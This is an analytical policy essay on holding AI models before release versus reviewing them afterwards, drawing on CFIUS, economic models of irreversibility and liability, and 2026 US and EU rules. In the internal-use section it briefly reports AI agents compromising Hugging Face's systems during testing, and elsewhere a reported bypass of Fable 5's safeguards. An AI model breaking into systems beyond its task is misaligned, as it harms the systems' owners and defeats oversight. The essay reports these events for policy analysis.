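A government could hold only the riskiest models. Suppose there are 100 hosted models and R is 2,850, the break-even value. On average, two of the models are dangerous, and catching one saves 3,000. Holding all 100 for 30 days costs 3,000 and saves 3,000, so there is no net benefit. If a quick test could pick out ten models that carry three-quarters of the risk, holding only those ten would cost 300 and save 2,250.

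The length of the hold matters in a similar way, because testing probably finds the easiest dangers first. Suppose a week of testing catches 30 percent of dangerous models and a month catches 50 percent. For the same hosted models, a seven-day hold loses 7 per model to delay and saves 18. Extending it to 30 days loses another 23 and saves only another 12. With open weights and R at zero, the extension is worthwhile because it saves another 73. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) presents a game-theoretic model in which the best window before release likewise gets shorter as the losses from delay grow, and longer when the new AI model is a bigger advance.

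### The value of waiting before an irreversible choice

The formula resembles an older result in environmental economics. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) studied activities with uncertain environmental costs. They concluded that in certain important cases the uncertainty lowers an activity's net benefit, and that an efficient policy will then generally restrict the activity.

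*Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) restates the argument with two periods. An owner can develop a piece of wild land now or wait. Developing now brings a known gain in the first period, but it is irreversible and may turn out to be a mistake. An owner who waits gives up that gain, then learns whether development would be a mistake and develops only if it would not. The later profits from a good outcome are available either way, so they cancel out. Waiting is better if the first period's gain is smaller than the chance of a mistake multiplied by the loss it would cause.

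This is a special case of the hold formula. The gain given up is bH, the chance of a mistake is q, and the loss from a mistake is R. The variable a does not appear because the owner learns everything in time, whereas examiners of an AI model may learn only part of what they need to know.

Economists call the extra value of keeping the choice open quasi-option value. Fisher and Hanemann (1989) calculate it in *Option Value* for a partly hypothetical case, a mountain habitat in Mexico where a wild relative of corn grows. Breeders might use the plant to produce a cheaper perennial crop. The expected future benefits are $3.111 billion from developing the land and $0.763 billion from preserving it, yet keeping the choice open is worth $0.328 billion. Developing immediately makes sense only if it brings at least that much more than preservation in the first period. A planner who ignored the chance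 to learn more would develop for any immediate gain.

An irreversible action can still be the right choice. In the passage Fisher and Hanemann quote from the 1974 article, irreversibility reduces an action's benefits, and the decision-maker then balances those benefits against the costs "in the usual way".

### When only release reveals the danger

Arrow and Fisher assume that the information arrives whether or not anyone develops the land. Biologists can study a wild plant without clearing its habitat. But Fisher and Hanemann point out that an oil company may have to drill exploratory wells offshore to find out whether there is enough oil. If only development can provide the information, the case for some development is stronger.

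AI models raise both kinds of question. Examiners can test before release whether a model can find software flaws, but it is much harder to predict how millions of people will combine it with other tools. For dangers that appear only in use, *a* is close to zero, and a longer hold mostly postpones their discovery.

*Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control* (Ottaviani and Wickelgren, 2023) analyzes the extreme case, in which nobody can learn an activity's true effect until it begins. A regulator can either block the activity at the start or allow it, observe the result and then order the firm to undo it at a cost. If the firm would go ahead in any case, the regulator should block the activity only when its expected effect on society is negative and the cost of undoing it is above a certain threshold.

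Suppose, with invented numbers again, that a product is equally likely to bring society a gain of 8 or a loss of 10 in its first year, and five times that gain or loss over the following years. The product is harmful on average. But if the regulator allows it and undoes it only when it turns out badly, the expected result is a loss of 1 in the first year and a gain of 20 later, minus half the cost of undoing it. Allowing the product is therefore better as long as undoing it costs less than 38.

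This is the best theoretical argument for review after the fact, and it fits hosted models well because they are cheap to withdraw. It doesn't fit open weights, which nobody can fully withdraw at any price. The article also identifies two side effects of later review:

- The threat of reversal can deter a firm from a useful activity. The regulator may then do better to promise not to reopen its decision, much as CFIUS does with safe harbor.
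- A firm that can influence the cost of undoing its activity will make that cost higher than is good for society. An AI developer that feared withdrawal could do this by publishing its weights.

A limited release may provide some of the information that a full release would, at less risk. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) propose that the regulator first choose between immediate release and a controlled trial, then use the results of any trial to decide whether to release the system or withdraw it. OpenAI's preview of GPT-5.6 with about 20 partners was a small step in this direction. But selected partners are unlikely to misuse the system as criminals might, so a trial without incidents is only weak evidence that a wider release would be safe.

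### How slowly to adopt a risky technology

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, ask how fast a new technology should spread through an economy. In their model, the new technology improves faster than the old one but may have a hidden danger that causes a disaster. If the disaster comes, some industries that have adopted the new technology can't switch back to the old one. The damage is proportional to how productive the new technology has become. As time passes without a disaster, society grows more confident that none is coming.

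They conclude that adoption should start slowly and speed up later, beginning with the industries where a disaster would do the least damage. Their main example assumes a 20 percent chance that the technology will cause a disaster, which would arrive after 20 years on average. Half of the industries using the technology could not switch back, and damages would range from one to five times an industry's output. Under these assumptions, full adoption should take about 40 years, or almost 60 if the technology improves faster.

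When the potential damage is large, a technology that improves faster should spread more slowly, for two reasons. The potential damage grows along with the technology's abilities, and more of the benefits lie further in the future, so a short delay loses a smaller share of them. If a disaster would cost an industry less than the technology produces there, faster improvement is a reason to adopt sooner.

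Acemoglu and Lensman's paper supports gradual adoption more strongly than a 30-day hold. Under their learning rule, 20 years without a disaster would reduce the 20 percent chance to about 8 percent, but 30 days would reduce it only to 19.9 percent. The case for a short hold therefore depends on the testing done during it. They also assume that society learns at the same speed however widely it uses the technology, though they acknowledge that early use might teach people more, which would favor experiments in a few industries.

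Testing during a hold may also produce knowledge that helps with later models, a benefit the hold formula leaves out. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), which models pauses in AI development, allows for this knowledge to lose value as models improve. If half its value remains after each step in capability, an eighth remains after three steps. Stronger models may make safety research more productive, which is a reason to pause later, but a later pause leaves the public unprotected against dangers that arise before it.

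### Why developers may take too little care

So far q has been fixed, but developers can lower it by testing more and building better safeguards. How much they do depends partly on how much they would lose from a dangerous release. Shavell's *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983) compares making people pay for harm after it happens with regulating their conduct beforehand. The choice depends on four things: who knows more about the risk, whether the responsible party could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue that party, and what each system costs to run.

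Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983) assumes that companies know how much harm they could do, while the regulator knows only the average. The regulator must therefore set one standard for everyone, which is too strict for the safer companies and too lenient for the more dangerous ones. Liability lets each company adjust its care to its own risk. But a company has no reason to worry about damages beyond what it can pay, or about harm for which nobody will sue it.

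Suppose a developer with $10 billion in assets could cause $100 billion of harm and has a 50 percent chance of being sued for it. If the harm occurs, the developer would pay $5 billion on average, so it has a financial reason to count only a twentieth of the damage.

Shavell finds that liability alone is best if companies can pay in full and are certain to be sued. If they are very unlikely to pay, regulation alone does as well as both together. Between these cases, the best policy combines liability with a lower standard than regulation alone would need, because the threat of having to pay leads the more dangerous companies to do more than the standard requires.

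A hold is a form of regulation in Shavell's sense, but withdrawing a model after release isn't a form of liability, because the developer loses future sales without paying for the harm already done. Review after the fact may therefore produce too little care even when the government acts quickly. For AI, Shavell's results favor a modest examination before release, together with liability for harm afterward, unless the possible harm is far beyond what a developer could pay. In that case the argument for regulation is much stronger, because the developer has little financial reason to use its better knowledge, although a regulator that knows less will still make mistakes.

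Some harm is also too large to repair with money, even if the developer is rich. The formula handles such harm badly because R is an average. If one dangerous model in 1,000 caused a catastrophe with a loss of 2.85 million units and the others did no lasting harm, R would be 2,850, the value at which the better choice changes in the hosted case. The decision would then depend on the probability of a rare event, which nobody can estimate well. A society might also reasonably pay more than the average loss to avoid a catastrophe.

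### False alarms and rivals who do not wait

Examiners will sometimes stop a safe model by mistake. Among 1,000 models with the original values, 20 are dangerous and examiners catch ten of them during the hold. If they also stop 5 percent of the safe models, they produce 49 false alarms, nearly five for every dangerous model they catch. If each false alarm costs another 100 units, the average cost of the hold rises from 30 to 34.9. That doesn't change the answer for open weights, but a much longer delay for each safe model could. Review after the fact has false alarms too, and the shutdown of Fable 5 may have been one.

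The case for a hold is also weaker if another developer releases an equally capable model, because the hold then prevents only the harm that the other model would not cause. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models this for open weights. Withholding them can delay defenders more than attackers, because sophisticated attackers may steal a model, distill one or use a foreign substitute, while small organizations defending themselves may have none of these options.

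In Commey's illustrative baseline, such attackers take about 1.05 years on average to find a substitute, and defenders take 1.43. At that rate, attackers would lack a substitute for about 65 percent of the first year on average. If they caused all the harm in the open-weights example, the saving would fall from 182.5 to about 118, still well above the cost of the hold. If they already had an equally good model, the saving would fall to zero. Less capable attackers have few alternatives, so they gain nearly the full benefit of a public release.

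Commey compares four policies across 2,048 combinations of assumptions and finds that the best one depends strongly on the ranges allowed for those assumptions. Keeping the model under controlled access is best in about 8 percent of cases with narrow ranges and 32 percent with wide ones. These results are a good reason to distrust any claim that open release or restriction is always safer, although the percentages are not probabilities.

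### What a delay can destroy

The formula counts a day of waiting as the loss of one day's benefit, but some losses from waiting are permanent. A patient may die before a treatment the model would have helped find, or a hospital may suffer a break-in through a flaw the model would have found in time. The OECD notes in its discussion of quasi-option value that both the benefits and the costs of a policy can be irreversible. Arrow and Fisher's reasoning then applies to the hold as well as to the release, so we can't choose between them on irreversibility alone.

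The formula should count these losses against the hold. If a 30-day hold caused permanent losses averaging 160 units per model, its total losses would be 190 units per model, and it would no longer be worthwhile even for open weights. People can keep using the previous models during a hold, so they lose only the difference between the old model and the new one. If most new models are only modest improvements, losses as high as 160 units would be unusual. The difference is largest for a major advance, which is also the kind of model most likely to bring new dangers.

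Giving selected defenders early access can reduce the loss, but only if they have time to use it. At Commey's baseline rates, defenders have about an 18 percent chance of putting protection in place during a 30-day window before sophisticated attackers find a substitute. A one-year window raises the chance to about 70 percent, but everyone else then waits a year for the model.

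## Which parts of the CFIUS process could apply to AI releases

A government that reviews AI models, before or after release, has to decide who examines them, what rules the examiners follow, and what a developer gets for cooperating. Congress and CFIUS answered these questions for foreign investment over several decades. Some of their answers would suit AI releases, but others rely on features of a company sale that a model release lacks, such as a single identifiable buyer.

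### Finding the danger rather than the deal

An AI regulator would seldom have to search for releases the way CFIUS searches for unfiled deals. Learning what a model can do is much harder than finding its release. Testers spent thousands of hours on Fable 5's safeguards, and Amazon still reported a way around them within two days of the launch. An AI regulator would therefore need skilled testers more than staff who search databases. It would also need something like CFIUS's tip line, because a graduate student with the same finding could not raise it on a White House call about another subject, as Amazon's chief executive could.

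CFIUS's test of threat, vulnerability and consequence applies only partly to AI releases. To assess threat, officials examine a particular buyer's intentions and capabilities. A public release has no particular buyer, and officials can safely assume that some users will be hostile, so they need to judge only how much those users could do with the model and how bad the results would be. Assessing threat matters again when a developer gives a model only to selected organizations. In the Mythos case, officials checked whether a South Korean telecommunications company had ties to China, which is close to CFIUS's ordinary work.

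CFIUS also publishes regulations defining which businesses count as sensitive. An AI rule could use the amount of training computation, which a developer can calculate in advance but which is only a rough guide to danger. Tests of dangerous abilities measure officials' concerns more directly, but nobody knows the scores until the model exists. Developers also can't plan for a passing score if it is secret.

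### What a developer would gain by submitting

A company that files with CFIUS can obtain safe harbor, and the law keeps its filing confidential. AI developers get much less protection under *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the executive order that President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, ten days before the Fable 5 shutdown. The order lets a developer ask whether its model is a "covered frontier model", show the model to the government before release, and help choose the partners who get early access. It calls for confidentiality and protection of intellectual property, but it creates no right that a company could enforce in court. It also doesn't assure developers that the government will take no action against a model after examining it.

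Questions about this exchange cast doubt on whether the program will work, according to Law360's *Trump's AI Cyber Directive Leaves Cos. Guessing At Upside*. *Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026) had argued in May that developers would have reason to accept two or three weeks of voluntary testing anyway, because no company wants headlines saying it bypassed federal testing shortly before criminals used its model, and because cooperation might spare the industry a mandatory system. Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity* predicts that the risk of scrutiny and reputational damage will make participation nearly mandatory in practice.

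These pressures work on famous companies. In the filing formula, a leading developer has a p close to 1, because officials will certainly notice its release, and a large U, because a shutdown would cut off its revenue. A small developer that publishes open weights has much less to lose, because it gives the weights away and they will have spread by the time an order arrives. The threat of withdrawal is therefore weakest for these releases, which withdrawal can't fix. To hear about them in advance, a government would need to require developers to notify it and actually fine those that don't.

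### Safe harbor when abilities emerge later

CFIUS can promise to leave a cleared deal alone because it knows most of what matters when it decides: the buyer, the business and the terms of the sale. But people keep discovering what an AI model can do after its release, as they connect it to new tools and find new jailbreaks. If the government had promised never to reopen its decision on a model, it could do nothing about an unforeseen danger.

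A narrower promise could still be worth having, such as one that covers a single version of a model, with the safeguards that examiners tested, for a year. During that time the government could restrict the model only on new evidence, and it would have to state in writing what was new. This would protect the developer from officials who changed their minds, or from a new administration that viewed the same facts differently. Anthropic got no such protection when its models came back.

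A safe harbor of this kind need not protect a developer from lawsuits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Dario Amodei's view that companies should remain liable for harm their carelessness causes, even if they comply with AI legislation. This fits Shavell's results. Examiners know less about a model than its developer does, so a developer that passes their test should still have reason to take care.

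### Interim measures and the people who decide

CFIUS's power to impose interim measures would suit hosted models, because a developer can restrict one in many ways short of a shutdown. It could stop taking new customers, require proof of identity, limit requests from each account or block a category of questions. Officials could also require the developer to keep records longer and search them for misuse. In June the Commerce Department restricted both models in their entirety at once. A brief shutdown might have been necessary while Anthropic built a better classifier, but a law with milder options would have let officials loosen the restriction in steps.

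Interim measures also need an end date, which the June letter lacked. For example, a law for AI could make restrictions lapse after 15 days unless officials published a finding that justified an extension.

For open-weight models, interim measures are most effective before publication, when they amount to a hold. After publication, officials can mainly put pressure on companies that host the model. Khawam (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about export controls in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. Those controls can still work after developers have lost control of the weights, but only if they are applied at the right chokepoints.

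Under the June 2 order, the Director of the NSA decides which models count as covered, but must consult several other officials, including the President's science and technology adviser. The NSA is well qualified to judge a model's hacking ability, but its job is security, and it has little reason to consider what hospitals or small businesses lose while they wait for a release. A committee modeled on CFIUS would also give a vote to an official who has reason to consider those losses.

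CFIUS is secretive too, but its criteria are public, and since *Ralls* it has had to show an owner the unclassified evidence before the President decides. The government's benchmark for AI models is classified. *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) says the Commerce Department's AI evaluators were reportedly told to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do. Some secrecy is sensible, because a detailed account of how a model broke into a network could help others do it, and developers could train their models on published test questions. But officials could publish the abilities they test for, the level that triggers a restriction and the reasons for each decision without revealing the details of an attack or the test questions.

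### Internal use before release

CFIUS can't review a transaction until somebody proposes or completes it. AI rules that begin at release have a similar gap. A developer can use a new model for months to write code, run experiments and help design its successor before any customer sees it. Review after release can't start during that time, and a hold on release may lengthen the time that only the developer has the model.

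A model can do harm before its release. OpenAI's agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems during internal training and testing, and a thief could steal a model's weights then as easily as after release. Under the June 2 order, developers may ask the government about models still under development, but the order doesn't restrict their own use of those models.

Amodei's outline for legislation, published in November 2026, directly addresses internal use. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Lifland, 2026) quotes the main passages. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and the government could block either step. The outline also includes a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier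 models. An agency could extend the wait. Customers could have the model from the first day, so the wait is not a pre-release hold.

*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months, and that the 14-day version Anthropic has adopted would delay it by 37 days. The effect is small because researchers would keep using the previous model, which is only slightly weaker. Lifland expects a 60-to-90-day wait to delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. Both estimates come from the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, so they are not independent. They also measure only the delay, and a wait could have further value if evaluators used it to find faults in the model before the developer relied on it to build the next one.

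Outsiders can't see whether a company obeys a rule about its own research, so Amodei wants evaluators to work inside each company with roughly an employee's access. He writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that Anthropic has already begun working with some. The independent auditors in CFIUS's rejected offer to Suirui would have had a similar role.

### Arrangements already in force

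The June 2 order allows the government to have a model for up to 30 days before the developer gives it to "other trusted partners". Those partners receive the model before the public does, and the order sets no interval between the two releases. Mondaq reports that officials had previously considered 90 days. The order also states that nothing in the section authorizes mandatory licensing or preclearance. The rules before 2025 were stricter in one respect, because President Biden had required leading developers to share safety test results with the government. Trump rescinded that order within hours of taking office (Loesel 2026, *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*).

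Officials completed the details in a separate framework by August 1, but the White House would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would use it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the framework was still unpublished. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted in October that the public did not know which models the framework covered, or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for the documents and reached an agreement with the administration in September. The administration then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

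The administration previewed the framework to some companies but largely left out open-source developers, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). A large company that has read the rules can prepare for them, while its smaller rivals have to guess what the rules are.

Accounts differ on how voluntary the system is. A CNBC report, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), cites two people who said that officials had begun deciding which companies could use the newest models, a choice developers used to make. A White House official replied that the government doesn't approve releases. On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord of voluntary commitments (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, 2026) that covers internal controls, audits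 and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). Neither the accord nor the June 2 order gives officials a new power to withdraw a model, so they still depend on older laws such as export controls to do that.

The European Union has such a power. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, unless the developer can show otherwise. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting that threshold or learning that it will, but doesn't need approval to release the model. The Commission can demand information and test the model itself. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Since August 2026 it has been able to impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide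 annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, on developers that refuse.

The EU system is the nearest existing equivalent of CFIUS for AI. A developer can offer commitments, which the Commission may make binding before declaring that it has no further grounds for action, much as CFIUS clears a deal with a mitigation agreement. The EU system also has limits similar to those of CFIUS. The Commission can order a recall of open weights but can't retrieve the copies, and the AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. A developer that withdraws a model from Europe may also still offer it elsewhere.

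### Proposals for the United States

*Check Before Launch* (Sexton 2026), written for the think tank Third Way, proposes mandatory vetting of the most powerful models. An independent evaluator would decide whether each model was safe to release, and a developer could not release one that failed. The evaluator could be CAISI (the Commerce Department's testing center) or a government-licensed private auditor. Defenders of critical infrastructure would get access first. Any decision to block a model would have a time limit and be as reversible as possible.

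The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that two House members introduced in July 2026, would also use private auditors. According to Sexton, an auditor that found an imminent risk of catastrophe would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Secretary, who could then suspend or restrict the model, even while it is still in development. The bill is closer to a call-in power than to a hold, because it would not require anyone to decide before each release whether the model should reach the public.

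Under Amodei's outline, government agencies or licensed auditors would test every frontier model, and the government could follow a defined administrative procedure to block a release that posed an unacceptable risk.

| Arrangement | Before release | After release | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2 order and framework | Voluntary government access for up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model | No new power | In force, framework unpublished |
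| EU AI Act | Duty to notify the Commission, no approval needed | Commission can test, restrict, withdraw or recall a model | In force |
| Third Way's vetting | Mandatory examination, and no release for a model that fails | Evaluation continues | Proposal |
| FRONTIER Act | Private audits, with no required decision on release | Commerce Secretary can suspend or restrict a model | Bill |
| Amodei's outline | Mandatory testing, power to block training, internal use or release | Public disclosure of serious incidents | Proposal |

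### The argument for acting after release

Most models are harmless, and reviewing them after release lets people use them immediately. Speed also matters to competition between countries, and RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that federal limits on releases could slow American innovation and help Chinese rivals. Later review lets officials assign their few skilled testers to models that have raised concerns, rather than to every launch.

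The best reason to prefer review after release may be that it is harder to abuse for political ends. An official who must approve every release can punish a company by doing nothing, and few people will notice that a model is a month late. The Center for American Progress imagines a government that secretly gives one political party early access to a new model before an election and denies it to the other. It also worries that a President might hold back one company's model and approve a rival's in which his family had invested. Officials who withdraw a popular product after release have to act openly and take it away from customers who already rely on it.

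The events of June and July weaken this argument. After one public withdrawal, OpenAI accepted a government-approved preview that no law required. Axios' *AI+ Government* describes the result as a "shadow AI policy" of intervening in particular companies without clear rules. If officials can withdraw any model for reasons they needn't publish, cautious developers will ask for permission first, and releases will be held with no deadline. Later review limits official power only if a law states the grounds for intervention and a court can check them. The Center for American Progress accepts that a President may need a temporary power to restrict models, but wants it paired with mandatory disclosure, judicial review and possibly a congressional override.

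Review after the fact would also need more capacity than its supporters sometimes assume. Officials would examine fewer models, but they would have only days to examine each one, and in June they had less than a day. During the review, the public would be either exposed to the model's risks or cut off from the model.

### The argument for mandatory holds

A hold protects people before anyone has noticed a danger. It can also be fairer, because every developer above the threshold faces the same examination, whether or not it is on good terms with the White House. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) argues in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* that the June 2 order created the basic structure of a workable system but failed to make it mandatory. Sexton points out that the United States already vets cars, medicines and nuclear technology before they reach the public. The history of CFIUS and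 merger control also supports holds, since Congress added compulsory advance notice to both systems after years of relying on the power to act later.

But the quality of an examination depends on the examiners' budget and methods. CAISI's budget is $15 million, which Sexton considers too small for systematic testing. If CAISI spent it all on 20 models a year, it would have $750,000 for each. The $100 million that Sexton proposes would raise this to $5 million. More money alone won't supply the methods for testing. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of a framework proposed by OpenAI, finds that the framework specifies measurement methods, thresholds and assessors much less fully than its other elements, and that most of what the system needs to work has yet to be built. Lifland supports giving the government power to block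 releases but thinks the science of risk assessment is too weak to avoid contested judgments.

Examiners who run out of time have to either approve a model they don't understand or ask for more time. CFIUS often asks for more time, and the parties withdraw their notice and file it again. A 30-day hold on an AI model could run past 30 days in the same way.

Private auditors would add capacity, but they would be paid by the companies they judge. Anthropic's June framework, as described in The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, includes a system for rating and assigning evaluators, so that developers couldn't choose the most lenient one. That would remove one of the worst incentives, though an auditor might still hesitate to offend a client in an industry that has so few. Private firms would also find it harder to use classified information, which matters for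 assessing the risks of cyberattacks and biological weapons.

A mandatory hold probably also needs a new law. Ball and Frazier examined the Defense Production Act, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act and the Communications Act, and concluded that none is a sound basis for compulsory vetting. The Defense Production Act comes closest because it lets the government gather information from industry, but Congress intended that power for studying supply chains and defense production. An AI hold would presumably need an amendment at least as explicit as the one that let the President block foreign takeovers.

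### Free speech and open weights

CFIUS never had to worry much about the First Amendment because buying a company is not ordinarily speech, but publishing model weights may be. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the question unsettled and argues that any licensing system for weights should include free-speech protections regardless. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, finds that the Court's rulings leave the federal government little room to regulate open models.

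American courts are especially suspicious of orders that stop publication in advance, so the constitutional objection to a hold is strongest for open weights, where a hold also does the most good. A developer that sells access to a hosted model can also make a speech claim, but a rule about operating a commercial service is probably easier to defend than a ban on publishing a file.

In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court set out procedures that a licensing system must follow. The censor had to approve a film or go to court within a short, fixed period, prove that the film was unprotected, and obtain a prompt ruling from a judge. A hold on weights could follow the same procedures, leaving the developer free to publish on the thirtieth day unless the government had persuaded a court to stop it. Under section 721, by contrast, no court can review the President's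 finding that a buyer is dangerous. A law on open weights that copied this part of the CFIUS process would be open to constitutional challenge.

### A hold for open weights and call-in powers for hosted models

A combined system would set different rules for hosted models and model weights. Developers above a published threshold would notify the government before any broad release. They could then offer a hosted model on their own schedule, while officials kept the power to call it in for review, demand information, run tests and impose interim measures with a deadline. Developers could not release weights until examiners had finished or their deadline had passed.

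A developer could host a model during the hold and publish its weights afterward. Moonshot hosted Kimi K3.1 Pro for 12 days before it published the weights. If every open developer did this for 30 days, most people could use the model throughout, and examiners could learn from real use while the developer could still withdraw it. The delay would mainly affect people who need to run or modify the model themselves, so the daily cost in the hold formula would be much lower. Small developers might need help paying for servers.

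This arrangement would also make it illegal for a developer that fears withdrawal to escape it by publishing the weights at once.

The main objection to a hold is foreign competition. An American hold doesn't bind Moonshot or Zhipu while they publish from China, so it could delay American open models and let Chinese rivals take their customers, the opposite of what the House committee chairs want. The government could forbid American companies to host unexamined foreign weights, which would cover most ordinary users but not a criminal who rents servers abroad. The benefit of the hold would then depend on how far American open models are ahead of Chinese ones.

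Distillation also makes the distinction between hosted models and open weights less clear, and even a brief hosted release can do lasting harm. The government might therefore need to hold a few hosted models too, if early tests show an ability that criminals could use immediately. That exception would give officials discretion again, and they might apply it to every model from a company they disliked. Published thresholds would make this harder, as would a rule that the hold ends automatically unless several agencies agree in writing to extend it.
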